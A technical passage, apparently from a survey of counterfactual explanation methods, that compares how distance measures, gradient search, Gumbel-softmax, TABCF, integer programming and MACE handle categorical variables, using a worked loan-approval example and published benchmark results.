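Each of these formulas treats the change in housing as equivalent to a change in income, which ranges from 5 thousand to 1.1 million depending on the formula. The applicant needs 14 thousand more in income, so owning a home is the nearest counterfactual if the equivalent income change is less than 14 thousand, and earning more is the nearest if it is greater. None of the formulas bases this amount on information about how people move house or get raises.

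### Balancing the two types

Statisticians have long known that Gower distance gives categories more weight than quantities. *Hybrid Density- and Partition-based Clustering Algorithm for Data with Mixed-type Variables* (2019) explains that this happens because a category contributes either 0 or 1, the smallest and largest possible values, while a quantity usually contributes something in between. In a counterfactual search, changing a category therefore usually adds more to the distance than changing a quantity, so the search tends to alter quantities and leave categories alone.

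van de Velden, Iodice D'Enza and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased mixed variables distance*, measured the imbalance by calculating how far apart two randomly chosen rows are in each column, on average. With range scaling and 500 rows, the average was 0.33 for a uniformly distributed quantity, 0.19 for a normally distributed one and 0.09 for a strongly skewed one. A categorical column with equally common categories averages 0.5 if it has two of them and 0.8 if it has five. A five-category column therefore counts almost nine times as much as the skewed quantity.

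Dividing by the MAD can instead give quantities more weight than categories. Two random values from a normal distribution differ by about 1.13 standard deviations on average, which is about 1.7 MADs and more than any categorical mismatch can add. Asael and colleagues give an example with two New York properties that differ in type, neighbourhood, bedrooms, bathrooms and floor area. The two categories add 2 to the distance and the three quantities add 15.04. A search that minimises this distance can therefore favour changing categories over quantities.

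Van de Velden and colleagues propose dividing each column's distance by its average over pairs of rows, so that every column contributes equally on average. For a categorical column in which a mismatch counts as 1, that average is the probability that two random people have different categories, 1 − Σp², where p is each category's share. If 50% of applicants rent, 20% live with family and 30% own, the average is 0.62, and changing housing adds 1/0.62 = 1.61 to the distance. The five incomes above differ by 43.6 thousand on average, so the raise adds 14/43.6 = 0.32.

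This gives an exchange rate of about 70 thousand, based on a principle from exploratory data analysis, where analysts don't want the choice of units or column types to determine which rows look alike. That principle has no particular connection with what an applicant can do. The method also assigns a large distance to changes in any column where nearly everyone has the same category.

Another option is to set no exchange rate between quantities and categories. *P²CE* (2026), a method that searches for several explanations at once, assumes that the length of a categorical change can't be measured directly. It treats the average change in the quantities, the largest change in any quantity and the number of changed columns as separate goals, and looks for rows that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other row does at least as well on every goal and better on one. This avoids adding income to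 housing, but it still favors changes of category. Owning a home and earning 54 each change one column, but only earning 54 changes a quantity, so owning a home does better on these goals. It would do better even than a raise of a single unit of currency, because a change of category adds nothing to the average or largest change in the quantities.

### Distances inferred from the data

All the mismatch-based formulas assign the same distance to a move from renting to living with family as to a move from renting to owning. Wilson and Martinez call this "overly simplistic" because it discards information in the table about which categories resemble each other. There are two main ways to recover that information.

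Value-difference measures compare the outcomes that go with each category. In a simple form, the distance between categories a and b is

δ(a, b) = Σ_c |P(c | a) − P(c | b)|

where P(c | a) is the share of rows in category a that have outcome c. Wilson and Martinez give the example of recognising apples by colour. Red and green come out closer to each other than red and blue, because red and green objects are often apples and blue ones are not. With the repayment rates from the target-encoding example (40% for renters, 55% for people living with family and 80% for owners), renting and living with family differ by 0.15 in the repayment rate and by 0.15 in the default rate, so their distance is 0.30. Renting and owning are 0.80 apart, and living with family and owning are 0.50 apart.

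On 48 datasets, the distances that Wilson and Martinez built on this idea classified rows more accurately on average than three earlier distances when the data mixed both types of column. This is good evidence that the measure captures something real about categories, at least for predicting outcomes.

For explanations, the measure can use the model's predictions instead of recorded outcomes. The distances then describe how the model treats the categories. But categories that tend to receive different predictions are far apart, so the category changes most likely to alter a decision also add the most distance.

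Association-based measures ignore the outcome and compare what the other columns look like for each category. Suppose half of renters have only a school education, a quarter have a bachelor's degree and a quarter have a master's, while for owners the shares are a quarter, a quarter and a half. Write r for the shares among renters and s for those among owners. One common measure is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which van de Velden and colleagues write in a form equivalent to

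δ = Σ (r − s) × log₂(r / s)

School contributes 0.25 × 1, a bachelor's degree contributes 0 and a master's contributes −0.25 × −1, so the distance is 0.5. With more columns, the program combines the results from each. The formula divides by zero when a level of education never occurs among owners. One software package replaces the zero with 0.00001, so the logarithm can reach 16.6, a figure that comes from the package's choice of small number rather than from the data.

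### From inferred distances to a counterfactual

*Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise) uses both kinds of measure so that a search designed for numbers can also change categories. The procedure has four steps.

1. Compute the distance between every pair of categories in a column, from the model's predictions or from the other columns.
2. Give each category a position on a line so that the gaps match those distances as closely as possible. This technique is called multidimensional scaling.
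3. Let the search move the row's position along that line.
4. Convert the new position to the nearest category before asking the classifier for a decision.

With the value-difference figures above, the second step places renting at 0, living with family at 0.30 and owning at 0.80, which reproduces all three gaps exactly. If the search moves the applicant to 0.10, the nearest category is still renting and the score stays at −0.7. Past 0.15 the category becomes living with family and the score rises to −0.3. Past 0.55 it becomes owning, and the bank approves the loan. The search can now approach a change of category gradually, and the result always decodes to a real category.

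The fit is perfect only because there are two outcomes, repaid or not, which already put the categories in a single order. Three equally distant categories can't keep their distances on a line. If each pair should be 1 apart, the best least-squares fit puts neighbours 0.67 apart and the outer two 1.33 apart, and the fit is equally good whichever category goes in the middle.

Van Looveren and Klaise support the method by showing that association-based distances put the education levels in the Adult data in a sensible order. It is encouraging that the program recovered this order from the other columns alone, but education is a favourable case because it has a known order, unlike housing or occupation. A sensible order also doesn't show that the distances between levels are the right size. They measured speed and interpretability on images of handwritten digits and a breast cancer table with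 30 real-valued columns. For categories they offer only the education plot and an example of a counterfactual, so the experiments don't show that inferred distances lead to better explanations than counting mismatches does.

The association-based version fails when a column is independent of the others. *ConDist*, a paper on a measure of this kind, gives a table of nine people with their height, weight and hair colour. Each hair colour occurs once with each height and once with each weight, so the distribution of heights is the same for blond, brown and black hair, and so is the distribution of weights. The distances between the three colours are therefore all zero. On the line, the colours share one point, so the program can't convert that position back to a single colour. Real columns are rarely this independent, but weak associations produce small distances, which make a change of category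 look easy only because the column is weakly related to the others.

In such cases Van Looveren and Klaise recommend the version based on model predictions. Seldon's software offers either version or a combination of the two. The association-based version compares shares of rows, so it also requires the user to divide numerical columns into bins, and the distances between housing categories can depend on the boundaries between income groups. The prediction-based version, however, assigns a distance of zero to two categories with the same average predictions, even if switching between them would change the decision for some individuals.

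### Similarity or effort

These formulas reflect a disagreement about what "close" should mean. A distance inferred from data treats two categories as close when the people in them are alike, but an applicant deciding what to do next is more likely to care how hard it is to move from one category to the other. These can differ. For example, renters and people living with family may have similar education and repayment records, but a renter whose parents live abroad can't move in with them.

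Mothilal and colleagues chose to count plain mismatches between categories. They considered distances based on how common each category is, but objected that frequency may not correspond to the difficulty of changing. Their example is education, where a new degree is hard to obtain compared with other changes of category, however many people already have one. Counting mismatches ignores how similar two categories are, so it can't treat a change as easy just because the categories are alike.

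The example also counts against plain mismatches, because if a degree is harder to obtain than other changes, a distance that adds 1 for every change of category is wrong about degrees too. Van Looveren and Klaise criticise DiCE, among other methods, for ignoring the relationships between categories. Duong, Li and Xu (2021), in *Causality-based Counterfactual Explanation for Classification Models*, similarly object that a measure with only two values can't express how similar two categories are. Both criticisms are correct, but the alternatives they propose measure similarity, not effort. Duong and colleagues compute distances from the internal coordinates of a neural network trained on the table, and that training includes no information about how hard it is for anyone to move between categories.

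Another approach is to ask people how to weight the columns. Mothilal and colleagues regard equal scaling as a default and say that users would ideally enter their own preferences across columns. *ElliCE* (2026), a method for finding counterfactuals that remain valid when the model changes slightly, defines a Gower-like distance in which each categorical column can have a weight that sets how much a change adds to the distance. Its experiments don't test these weights because they use ordinary Euclidean distance. A single weight per column also can't distinguish one change of housing from another, which would require a separate distance for each pair of categories.

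Such a table can also give a change and its reverse different values, which most of the distances above cannot. Gower distance, for example, treats gaining a master's degree and losing one as equally large changes. But the table is laborious to fill in. A column with ten categories has 90 possible changes, and Duong and colleagues point out that even experts find it hard to assign them precise values.

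Effort is not always the right standard either, because some people want an explanation so they can challenge a decision. Russell trained a model to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. Only 6% of the students in the data identified as black, and Russell observes that this made the distance in Wachter and colleagues' earlier experiment penalise changes of race heavily. The model's racial bias therefore showed up only in explanations for black students.

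For one student who was not black and whose predicted grade was above average, Russell's program listed three changes that would each have brought the prediction below average. The nearest was an LSAT score of 33.9 instead of 39.0, the next was a grade average of 2.5 instead of 3.1, and the last was being black. A distance based on how hard each change is to make would rule out the last explanation, since nobody can change their race, but that explanation is the one that gives a student grounds to contest the model.

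## Gradient search and impossible category values

Once a program has a distance measure, it has to find the nearest row that gets the desired decision. Wachter and colleagues used gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks. The gradient gives the rate at which the model's output changes as each input changes. The program moves every input a little in the direction that helps, recomputes the gradient and repeats. This suits income, because an income plus a small amount is still an income. Housing categories have no values between them, so a gradient search has to move through numbers that don't represent any category, and it can stop at one of them.

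### The 2017 search

Training a network means adjusting its weights to fit fixed data. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the data instead. If y′ is the output the person hoped for, the search solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is the squared gap between the model's output and the target, and the second is the distance from the query row. The number λ sets how much the gap counts relative to the distance. The search has four steps.

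1. Start from random values for x′.
2. Take gradient steps that reduce the sum of the two terms. The 2017 experiments used ADAM, a common form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each input.
3. Increase λ and continue until the output is close enough to the target.
4. Repeat from other random starting values and keep the best result, since a single run can get stuck at a row that beats its immediate neighbours but isn't the best overall.

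Suppose only the loan applicant's income can change, the target score is 0, and the distance is the change in income divided by the MAD of 10. With λ = 1, the best income is still 40, because raising it would add more to the second term than it would subtract from the first. With λ = 10, the best income is 52, which scores −0.1, and with λ = 100 it is 53.8, which scores −0.01. The best income approaches 54 as λ grows but never reaches it. A bank that approves at 0 or above would refuse the applicant at 53.8, so whether an explanation is valid can depend on the tolerance in the third step.

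The method gives readable answers when every column is numerical. Using data on diabetes risk among women of Pima heritage, Wachter and colleagues looked for changes that would give each woman a risk score of 0.5, keeping every value within the range of the training data. In one explanation, changing only the woman's insulin level, to 154.3, gave a score of 0.51.

### A race of 0.3

Their other test included a category, race, which the data code as 0 for white and 1 for black. They trained a small neural network to make the same prediction as Russell's law-school model from race, grade average (GPA) and LSAT score. An average prediction is 0 on the network's scale, and they searched for changes that would bring each of five students to that average. With plain squared distance, which doesn't rescale the columns, the LSAT scores changed by at most 2.3 points. These are the results for race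 and GPA with the same distance.

| Student | Race in the data | Race after the search | GPA in the data | GPA after the search | GPA with race fixed at 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 3.5 | −1.6 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.3 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 0 | −1.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 8.4 |

None of the five values of race in the third column is a valid code. The network had only received 0 or 1 for race, but it computes an output for any number. It gave white students higher predictions, and moving race below 0 raised the prediction further. The search therefore moved race below 0 for the three students with below-average predictions, and upwards for the two with above-average ones.

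Wachter and colleagues ran the search twice for each student, once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the closer result. Capping race between 0 and 1 would have removed the negative values but still allowed values like 0.3 and 0.9. With race fixed, every row has a valid value, and the explanations for both black students include a change to white, which exposes the network's bias. But the search now has to make larger changes to other columns, and it returned grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Plain squared distance counts a one-point change in GPA the same as a one-point change in LSAT score, even though LSAT scores have a much wider range.

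Dividing by the MAD eliminated the impossible grades, and GPA then stayed the same for all five students. Race still came out at 0.1 or 0.2 for four of them when the search could vary it freely. Rounding these values to 0 can make the counterfactual miss its target. For the first student, the free search gave an LSAT score of 35.0 and a race of 0.1. With race fixed at 0, the score had to fall to 34.0 before the prediction reached the average. Rounding the race to 0 and keeping the score at 35.0 would therefore leave the student about one LSAT point away from the target.

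### One run for each combination

In principle, fixing the categorical variables and searching over the numerical ones works for any table. For the loan applicant, this takes nine runs, one for each combination of housing and education, and each run adjusts only income. All nine results are coherent, and the closest valid one is the nearest counterfactual as long as every run finds the best income for its combination.

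However, the number of runs multiplies with each new column. At one second each, the 4¹¹ runs for the FICO data would take more than 48 days to produce one borrower's explanation. Russell avoided this by using a solver that accepts only whole categories. Gradient methods usually use a relaxation, which lets a yes-or-no entry take any value between 0 and 1 during the search, and convert the results back to real categories later.

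### Two failures on the loan application

Under a relaxation, the applicant's housing starts at (1, 0, 0), for renting. Raising the third entry, for owning, increases the score by up to 1.0. Lowering the first entry doesn't change the score, because renting carries 0 points, but it adds distance. Gradient search therefore raises the owning entry and leaves the renting entry at 1. At (1, 0, 1) the score is 2.0 + 0 + 1.0 + 0.5 − 3.2 = 0.3, so the formula approves an applicant who both rents and owns the same home. This impossible row is at L1 distance 1 from the original codes, while a real move from renting to owning is at distance 2.

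A rule that the entries must add up to 1 would exclude (1, 0, 1), but it would allow an income of 46 with housing at (0.6, 0, 0.4). The score is 2.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 − 3.2 = 0, exactly enough for approval. To get a legal row, the program picks the category with the largest entry, which is renting. The decoded applicant rents, earns 46 and scores −0.4, so the bank refuses, and the row is now coherent but no longer valid. A person who followed this advice would raise their income by 6 thousand and still be refused, because a renter with a bachelor's degree needs an income of 54.

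Rounding to owning instead would give an approved row with a score of 0.6. The raise would then be unnecessary, since an owner with this applicant's degree is approved at an income of 40.

### How DiCE handles categories

Mothilal and colleagues built DiCE to produce several different counterfactuals at once for any model that has a gradient. It scales quantities to run from 0 to 1, one-hot encodes the categories and relaxes their entries. It then minimises

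decision loss + 0.5 × distance − diversity + penalty

The decision loss is max(0, 1 − s), where s is the model's raw score in favour of the desired outcome, with the threshold at 0. It penalises any score below 1, even one already past the threshold, but unlike the squared gap in the 2017 objective, it does not penalise overshooting. The resulting margin can offset some of the score lost in rounding. With an income of 56 and housing at (0.6, 0, 0.4), the applicant scores 0.5. Rounding to renting lowers the score by 0.4 to 0.1, so the bank still approves. The drawback is that the applicant is given an income target of 56 when 54 would be enough.

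The diversity term is the determinant of a matrix whose entries are 1/(1 + distance) for each pair of counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals a distance d apart, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 when they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1, and close to 1 when they are far apart.

For each categorical column, DiCE adds up the entries, subtracts 1 and penalises the difference, which the published code squares. Renting and owning together, (1, 0, 1), incur a penalty of 1 before weighting, but (0.6, 0, 0.4) incurs none because its entries already add up to 1. The penalty therefore discourages the first failure on the loan application, without ruling it out, and has no effect on the second. Mothilal and colleagues describe the penalty as high, but its default weight is 0.1 in the code from InterpretML, the open-source project behind the DiCE software. At that weight, setting owning to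 1 as well as renting adds 0.1 to the total through the penalty but takes 1.0 off the decision loss.

When the search ends, DiCE picks the largest entry in each categorical column, which guarantees a valid category. It then undoes small changes one by one in the numerical columns, but not the categorical ones, for as long as the desired decision holds.

On 500 test rows from each of four datasets, nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid, so the final rounding rarely spoiled the decision. As a further safeguard, the code rounds a copy of the current row after every step, runs the classifier on the copy, and stores it if the decision is right. The search then continues from the fractional values. If the row at the end of the search is invalid, the program returns a stored one.

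### Why rounding at every step freezes a category

Rounding the row used in the search, rather than a copy of it, can prevent a category from ever changing. Suppose each step moves an entry by at most 0.1, and the applicant's housing goes from (1, 0, 0) to something like (0.9, 0.04, 0.1). The entry for renting is still the largest, so rounding returns housing to (1, 0, 0). The same thing happens at every later step, so the applicant is still renting after a thousand steps, even though every gradient pointed towards owning.

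The category changes from renting to owning only if a single step raises the entry for owning above the entry for renting. If the two entries move by equal amounts in opposite directions, each must move by more than 0.5. DiCE's learning rate is 0.05, and ADAM usually moves an entry by about that much or less. Without the rounding after each step, about ten such steps would add up to a change of category.

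A search that rounds categories after every step keeps each increase in income but undoes any change to housing that is too small to reach another category. It will therefore reach approval by raising income, even when changing housing would give a nearer counterfactual under the distance it uses.

### Soft values for the gradient, hard values for the classifier

A technique called Gumbel-softmax avoids both problems by keeping two versions of every category. One is a set of weights that can change gradually, and the other is a one-hot list for the classifier. Let πᵢ be the weight of category i. The program draws a random number gᵢ for each category from the Gumbel distribution, which it can do by computing −log(−log u) for a random u between 0 and 1. The soft value of the category is

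yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The soft values always add up to 1. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how close they come to a one-hot list.

Suppose the weights are 0.6 for renting, 0.1 for living with family and 0.3 for owning, and the random draws are 0.1, −0.3 and 1.2. With τ = 1, the soft values are (0.38, 0.04, 0.57). Owning has the largest, so the hard version is (0, 0, 1). With τ = 0.5, the soft values would be (0.31, 0.00, 0.69), which is closer to the hard version. The Gumbel distribution is useful because, over many draws, each category has the largest soft value with a probability equal to its weight, which is 30% for owning.

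The classifier receives (0, 0, 1) and gives the applicant, who still earns 40, a score of 0.3. The hard version has no useful gradient because a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change which category is chosen. The program therefore calculates the gradient as if the classifier had received the soft values. This approximation can point in a slightly wrong direction. But the program adds the resulting small changes to the stored weights, which are never rounded, so the weight for owning can rise from 0.30 to 0.31 and keep rising.

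The classifier never receives a fractional category, so it can't approve a blend of categories. But because the draws are random, the same weights can decode to renting on one draw and owning on the next. The program should therefore return the exact row that the classifier approved.

*ElliCE* applies the same formula directly to the one-hot entries. During the gradient steps, it also draws complete rows with real categories and stops once at least one meets its conditions. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) uses the technique to pass the classifier's gradient to the categorical columns of a diffusion model, one of the generative models that later methods rely on.

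### TABCF

*TABCF* (Panagiotou, Heurich and colleagues, 2024) combines Gumbel-softmax with a search for counterfactuals in latent space, the continuous internal coordinates in which a generative model represents rows. The model's encoder turns a row into coordinates, and its decoder turns coordinates back into a row. Both are transformers, networks that can relate every column to every other. TABCF trains this model before starting the search.

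1. The encoder converts the query row into coordinates z₀, and the search starts there.
2. The decoder turns the current coordinates z into a row. It keeps each scaled quantity between 0 and 1 and uses Gumbel-softmax to give each categorical column exactly one value.
3. The classifier scores that row. The loss adds the same decision loss as in DiCE, the L1 distance between the decoded row and the query row, and the straight-line distance between z and z₀.
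4. The gradient passes back through the decoder to z, which moves a little, and the cycle repeats for up to 5,000 steps.

Panagiotou and colleagues tested TABCF on five datasets: Adult, the credit default table, Bank Marketing (whether a bank's client subscribes to a term deposit), Give Me Some Credit (serious late payment) and Lending Club (loan repayment). From each, they took 1,000 rows not used in training that the classifier had put in the undesired class. They compared TABCF with the 2017 search, DiCE, and two other latent-space methods, REVISE and C-CHVAE. The results below are averages over the five datasets. The last three columns cover only valid counterfactuals, and the final one gives the total change in the numerical variables after standardisation.

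| Method | Validity | Categorical columns changed | Numerical columns changed | Size of numerical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 search | 0.92 | none (frozen) | 100% | 4.18 |
| DiCE | 0.93 | 18% | 85% | 2.12 |
| REVISE | 0.54 | 25% | 98% | 2.44 |
| C-CHVAE | 0.97 | 29% | 100% | 0.43 |
| TABCF | 0.99 | 27% | 83% | 1.17 |

TABCF found a valid row most often, although C-CHVAE was only two points behind and made smaller numerical changes. REVISE's scores varied widely across datasets, from 0.88 on Lending Club to 0.13 on Give Me Some Credit.

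The 0.13 probably doesn't hold for REVISE in general. Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021), in *CARLA*, a software library for comparing counterfactual methods, ran REVISE on their own version of Give Me Some Credit and reported success for 100% of the refused rows. Panagiotou and colleagues took all their baselines from this library. The two studies used different classifiers and prepared the data differently, and the success of a gradient search evidently depends a great deal on such choices.

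Several of the library's methods couldn't handle columns with more than two categories, so Pawelczyk and colleagues reduced each such column to two, the most common value and everything else, for example "husband" and "non-husband". In their overview, they describe the 2017 search, DiCE and REVISE as handling binary categories. The TABCF test used columns with more categories, and its illustration of DiCE shows one with seven. The baselines may have done worse partly because the library hadn't prepared them for such columns.

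### Do these methods neglect categories?

Panagiotou and colleagues argue that the older methods have a feature-type bias, meaning they tend to change one type of column more often than its influence on the decision warrants. In their main example, the Adult dataset, numerical columns made up 94% of DiCE's changes. They compared this with each column's SHAP scores, which showed that education and occupation helped some people considerably, while capital gains and losses helped only at extreme values. Yet REVISE and C-CHVAE relied heavily on capital gains and losses, and DiCE rarely changed the categorical columns.

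This is the right kind of comparison, since it sets the changes against the influence of the columns. It covers only one of the five datasets, however, and Adult turns out to be the most favourable one for the argument. Multiplying the published rates of change by the number of columns of each type gives the share of all changes that fell on numerical columns:

| Dataset | Numerical columns | DiCE | TABCF |
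|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4 of 12 | 95% | 45% |
| Bank Marketing | 7 of 16 | 78% | 66% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 6 of 9 | 90% | 74% |
| Lending Club | 8 of 12 | 90% | 87% |
| Credit default | 14 of 23 | 82% | 80% |

TABCF and DiCE behave very differently on Adult but almost identically on the credit default and Lending Club data. On all five datasets, TABCF also changes numerical columns more than their number alone would suggest. On average, it changed 83% of numerical columns, close to DiCE's 85%. TABCF's rate for categorical columns is less certain. The summary gives 27%, but the results for the separate datasets average about 39%, which would make it the method that changes categories most.

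Two of the baselines have high rates of numerical changes for simpler reasons than bias. The version of the 2017 search in this test kept every category at its original value, so all its changes had to be numerical. Wachter and colleagues tried both values of race, so this version doesn't match how they handled categories.

The other explanation is how changes are counted. A numerical column counts as changed if its value differs at all, so raising the applicant's income from 40 to 40.001 counts as much as buying a home. Latent-space methods produce many tiny differences because a decoder rarely reproduces a number exactly. Pawelczyk and colleagues noticed that REVISE made small changes in total but spread them over many columns, and thought imprecise reconstruction was the likely cause. When they reversed its changes on Adult one after another, an average of 8.65 were unnecessary with the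 neural network classifier, compared with 0.53 for DiCE. TABCF also has a decoder, so its 83% may include many changes too small to matter. In a categorical column, a decoding error counts only if it switches the category.

Panagiotou and colleagues attribute DiCE's behaviour on Adult partly to rounding. They report that all the baseline implementations round categories after every optimisation step, and they plot a DiCE run in which the gradient twice starts to change a category and the rounding reverses it. They also say that the penalty on the sum of the entries discourages any change to the list.

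The rounding would certainly have this effect, as the arithmetic for the applicant's housing shows. The point about the penalty is only partly right, because moving from (1, 0, 0) to (0.9, 0, 0.1) leaves the sum at 1 and so adds no penalty. Rounding after each gradient step can't explain C-CHVAE's results, because that method takes no gradient steps. It samples points at growing distances in latent space until one decodes to a suitable row. On Adult, it changed 23% of the categorical columns and every numerical one, which looks more like the result of imprecise decoding than of categories being unable to change.

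DiCE's published code also differs from the account in the TABCF paper. In the gradient version that InterpretML documents, rounding the row itself during the search is optional and off by default. This version also starts the search next to the query row by default, whereas Mothilal and colleagues started from random values. A random start can give any category the highest value, while a start at (1, 0, 0) means the search has to close the full gap between renting and another category. In the examples from Mothilal and colleagues, DiCE changed education on Adult, and on COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants, it changed race and the severity of the charge. Frozen categories therefore result from some of DiCE's settings, not from its objective. InterpretML's library now uses random sampling by default, so a method described only as "DiCE" may not use gradient search at all.

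The distance measure may be another reason counterfactuals tend to change numerical variables. When these variables are scaled from 0 to 1, L1 distance on one-hot codes favours changing them over changing categories, much as Gower distance does, however well the gradient handles categories. TABCF's loss includes such a distance, which might help explain why it still changes so many numerical columns.

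No independent repetition of the TABCF test has appeared, but two of its four authors ran the method again in 2026 as a baseline for FlowCF. Across six datasets, Panagiotou and Ntoutsi report that TABCF had a validity of 0.926 and changed 46% of categorical columns and 90% of numerical ones. The near-perfect validity of the earlier test was not fully reproduced. The new results support the claim that TABCF changes categories readily, but they also show that a method can do this and still change nearly all numerical columns.

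Two of the six datasets have no categorical columns, and on these every competitor changed every numerical column of every row, so neglect of categories can't be the reason. FlowCF changed only 19% of the columns on one of these datasets and 41% on the other, because it can keep a numerical value exactly as it was. Much of the apparent preference for numbers in the 2024 test therefore seems to come from methods that always change every numerical value.

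The 2024 paper's results can't separate these causes, because TABCF differs from the baselines in its generative model, its loss and its treatment of categories. The paper's one ablation, an experiment that alters parts of a method to see what each contributes, tested 25 combinations of the two distance weights on Adult and used Gumbel-softmax in all of them. Running DiCE twice on the same rows with the same classifier, once with rounding at every step and once without, would test the diagnosis directly. The published code already has a setting for this.

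## Search by solvers and by real examples

Gradient methods let a category take fractional values during the search and convert them to a single category afterwards, which can undo the desired change in the model's decision. A search can avoid this by treating coherence and validity as hard constraints, which every result must meet even if that moves it farther from the original row. Some methods pass these constraints to a solver, a general-purpose program that finds the best values for a set of variables under stated conditions. Others build candidates only from whole categories, often copied from real rows, and check each candidate with the model.

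### An integer program for linear models

Russell wrote the constraints for columns like those in the FICO data, which hold either a quantity between L and U or one of k codes. Each code has an indicator, d₁ to dₖ, and one more indicator, d₀, means that the column holds a quantity. F is the filler value, and c is the column's numerical entry. The mixed polytope is the set of values that satisfy

d₀ + d₁ + … + dₖ = 1

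c = F − down + up

0 ≤ down ≤ (F − L) × d₀

0 ≤ up ≤ (U − F) × d₀

0 ≤ each indicator ≤ 1

(The paper prints the limit on "down" with L and F reversed, which would make it negative.) If a code's indicator is 1, d₀ has to be 0, so "down" and "up" are 0 and the entry stays at F. If d₀ is 1, every code's indicator is 0 and the entry can move anywhere between L and U. A purely nominal column such as housing has no quantity, so it needs only indicators that add up to 1.

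A polytope is a solid with flat sides, and every corner of this one is a legal value. Minimising a linear function over it leads to a corner. But the condition that the bank approves slices through the solid and creates new corners, some of them at fractional values. Russell therefore also requires every indicator to be exactly 0 or 1, which turns the search into an integer program:

minimise Σ wₖ(riseₖ + fallₖ) + Σ vⱼdⱼ

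subject to: score ≥ 0; the mixed polytope for every column; every indicator is 0 or 1

Here wₖ is the distance added per unit of change in column k, and vⱼ is the distance added by switching to category j, which is 0 if j is the person's current category. Writing each numerical change as a nonnegative rise minus a nonnegative fall keeps the distance linear despite its absolute values.

For the loan applicant, let r be the rise in income in thousands. With income divided by its MAD of 10 and a distance of 1 for each changed category, the program is

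minimise r/10 + (1 − rents) + (1 − bachelor's)

subject to: 0.05 × (40 + r) + 0.4 × family + owns + 0.5 × bachelor's + master's − 3.2 ≥ 0

rents + family + owns = 1, and school + bachelor's + master's = 1

r ≥ 0, and the six indicators are each 0 or 1

Solvers commonly use a procedure called branch and bound, which works as follows here.

1. The solver ignores the 0-or-1 rule. The best answer is then housing at (0.3, 0, 0.7), with a score of 0 and a distance of 0.7. No applicant can have this housing status, but the result proves that no legal row is nearer than 0.7.
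2. The entry for owning is fractional, so the solver splits the problem in two, with "owns" fixed at 1 in one branch and at 0 in the other.
3. With "owns" at 1, the applicant scores 0.3 at a distance of 1, and every indicator is whole.
4. With "owns" at 0, even fractional values can't bring the distance below 1.4. Nothing in this branch can beat 1, so the solver discards it.

Owning a home is therefore the nearest counterfactual. The solver proved this by solving three small problems, while solving one for each combination of categories would have taken nine. The proof holds only for this distance. With Russell's own weights, the same solver would return an income of 54 instead.

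Russell's method then looks for more explanations. After each one, it forbids the changes just proposed, one at a time, and immediately lifts any ban that leaves no approved row. It stops when an explanation repeats. For the applicant, it first forbids home ownership. An income of 54 then ties with an income of 44 plus a master's degree, both at a distance of 1.4. If the solver picks the income of 54, the method forbids changes in income and next finds a master's degree combined with a move to the family home. Forbidding either of those changes would leave no approved row, so the method ends with the three routes to approval. If the solver picks the other option, the final list can leave out the income of 54.

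### What the method showed about race

Gradient search had given the five law students impossible values for race. Russell treats race as a column whose numerical part can only be 0 and whose single code stands for 1, so race cannot take a value in between. The table compares the resulting explanations with those that Wachter and colleagues reported after fixing race at 0 or 1. Each explanation in the table would move the student's prediction to the average or past it.

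| Student | Race and LSAT in the data | Wachter and colleagues | Russell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not black, 39.0 | LSAT 34.0 | LSAT 33.9, or GPA 2.5, or black |
| 2 | not black, 48.0 | LSAT 32.4 | LSAT 32.3, or black |
| 3 | black, 28.0 | LSAT 33.5 and white | LSAT 31.6 and not black |
| 4 | black, 28.5 | LSAT 35.8 and white | LSAT 38.8 and not black |
| 5 | not black, 18.3 | LSAT 34.9 | LSAT 36.4 |

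The two studies used different classifiers, so the small differences in LSAT scores mean little. More importantly, only Russell's lists show that being black would have been enough to bring the first two students below average. The nearest explanation for both students was a lower LSAT score, so the solver found race only because it had a rule for finding further explanations.

Longer lists are less useful. On the FICO data, the early explanations usually change one to three columns, but one of the last explanations changes thirteen columns and sets the age of a borrower's oldest account to 803 months, or about 67 years. Russell advises shortening the lists before showing them to consumers.

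### Turning the model into a formula

Russell's program requires a linear model. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues extended the idea to other models with MACE (Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations). MACE requires only that the model can be written as a simple computer program, which it translates into a logical formula. For a decision tree, the formula lists the conditions along each path and the decision at its end. For a neural network unit that replaces negative sums with 0, the formula holds when either the sum z is at least 0 and the output is z, or z is below 0 and the output is 0.

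MACE combines this formula with two others, which require the row to lie within a distance δ of the query row and every column to have a legal value within the range of the training data. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver then checks whether any row satisfies all three. If it finds one, MACE tries a smaller δ, and if it proves that none exists, MACE tries a larger one. Each check halves the interval that contains the smallest possible distance.

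For the same applicant, MACE can search by Gower distance (the average change per column), with education treated as a scale with a range of 2. The solver finds an approved row within 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. It proves that there is none within 0.03125, because at that distance no category can change and income can rise only to 49.4. The next check succeeds at 0.0469, then another fails at 0.0391. After these seven checks, MACE has an approved row with an income between 54 and 54.06, and a proof that no approved row lies within 0.0391.

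The user chooses a tolerance ε, and the returned row is at most ε farther away than the nearest possible one. Tightening the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.00001 raises the number of checks only from ten to seventeen.

MACE found a coherent and valid row every time in the tests on Adult, Credit and COMPAS, with all four kinds of model, while Feature Tweaking and Actionable Recourse often failed. Karimi and colleagues also compared MACE's results with the nearest row in the dataset that already had the desired decision. Under the average-change distance, MACE's rows were 80% to 93% closer on Adult but 3% to 8% closer on COMPAS. COMPAS has five columns and 5,278 rows, so the data probably contain most of the useful combinations.

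The drawback is time. The following are average times for one explanation with a tolerance of 0.001 and the same distance.

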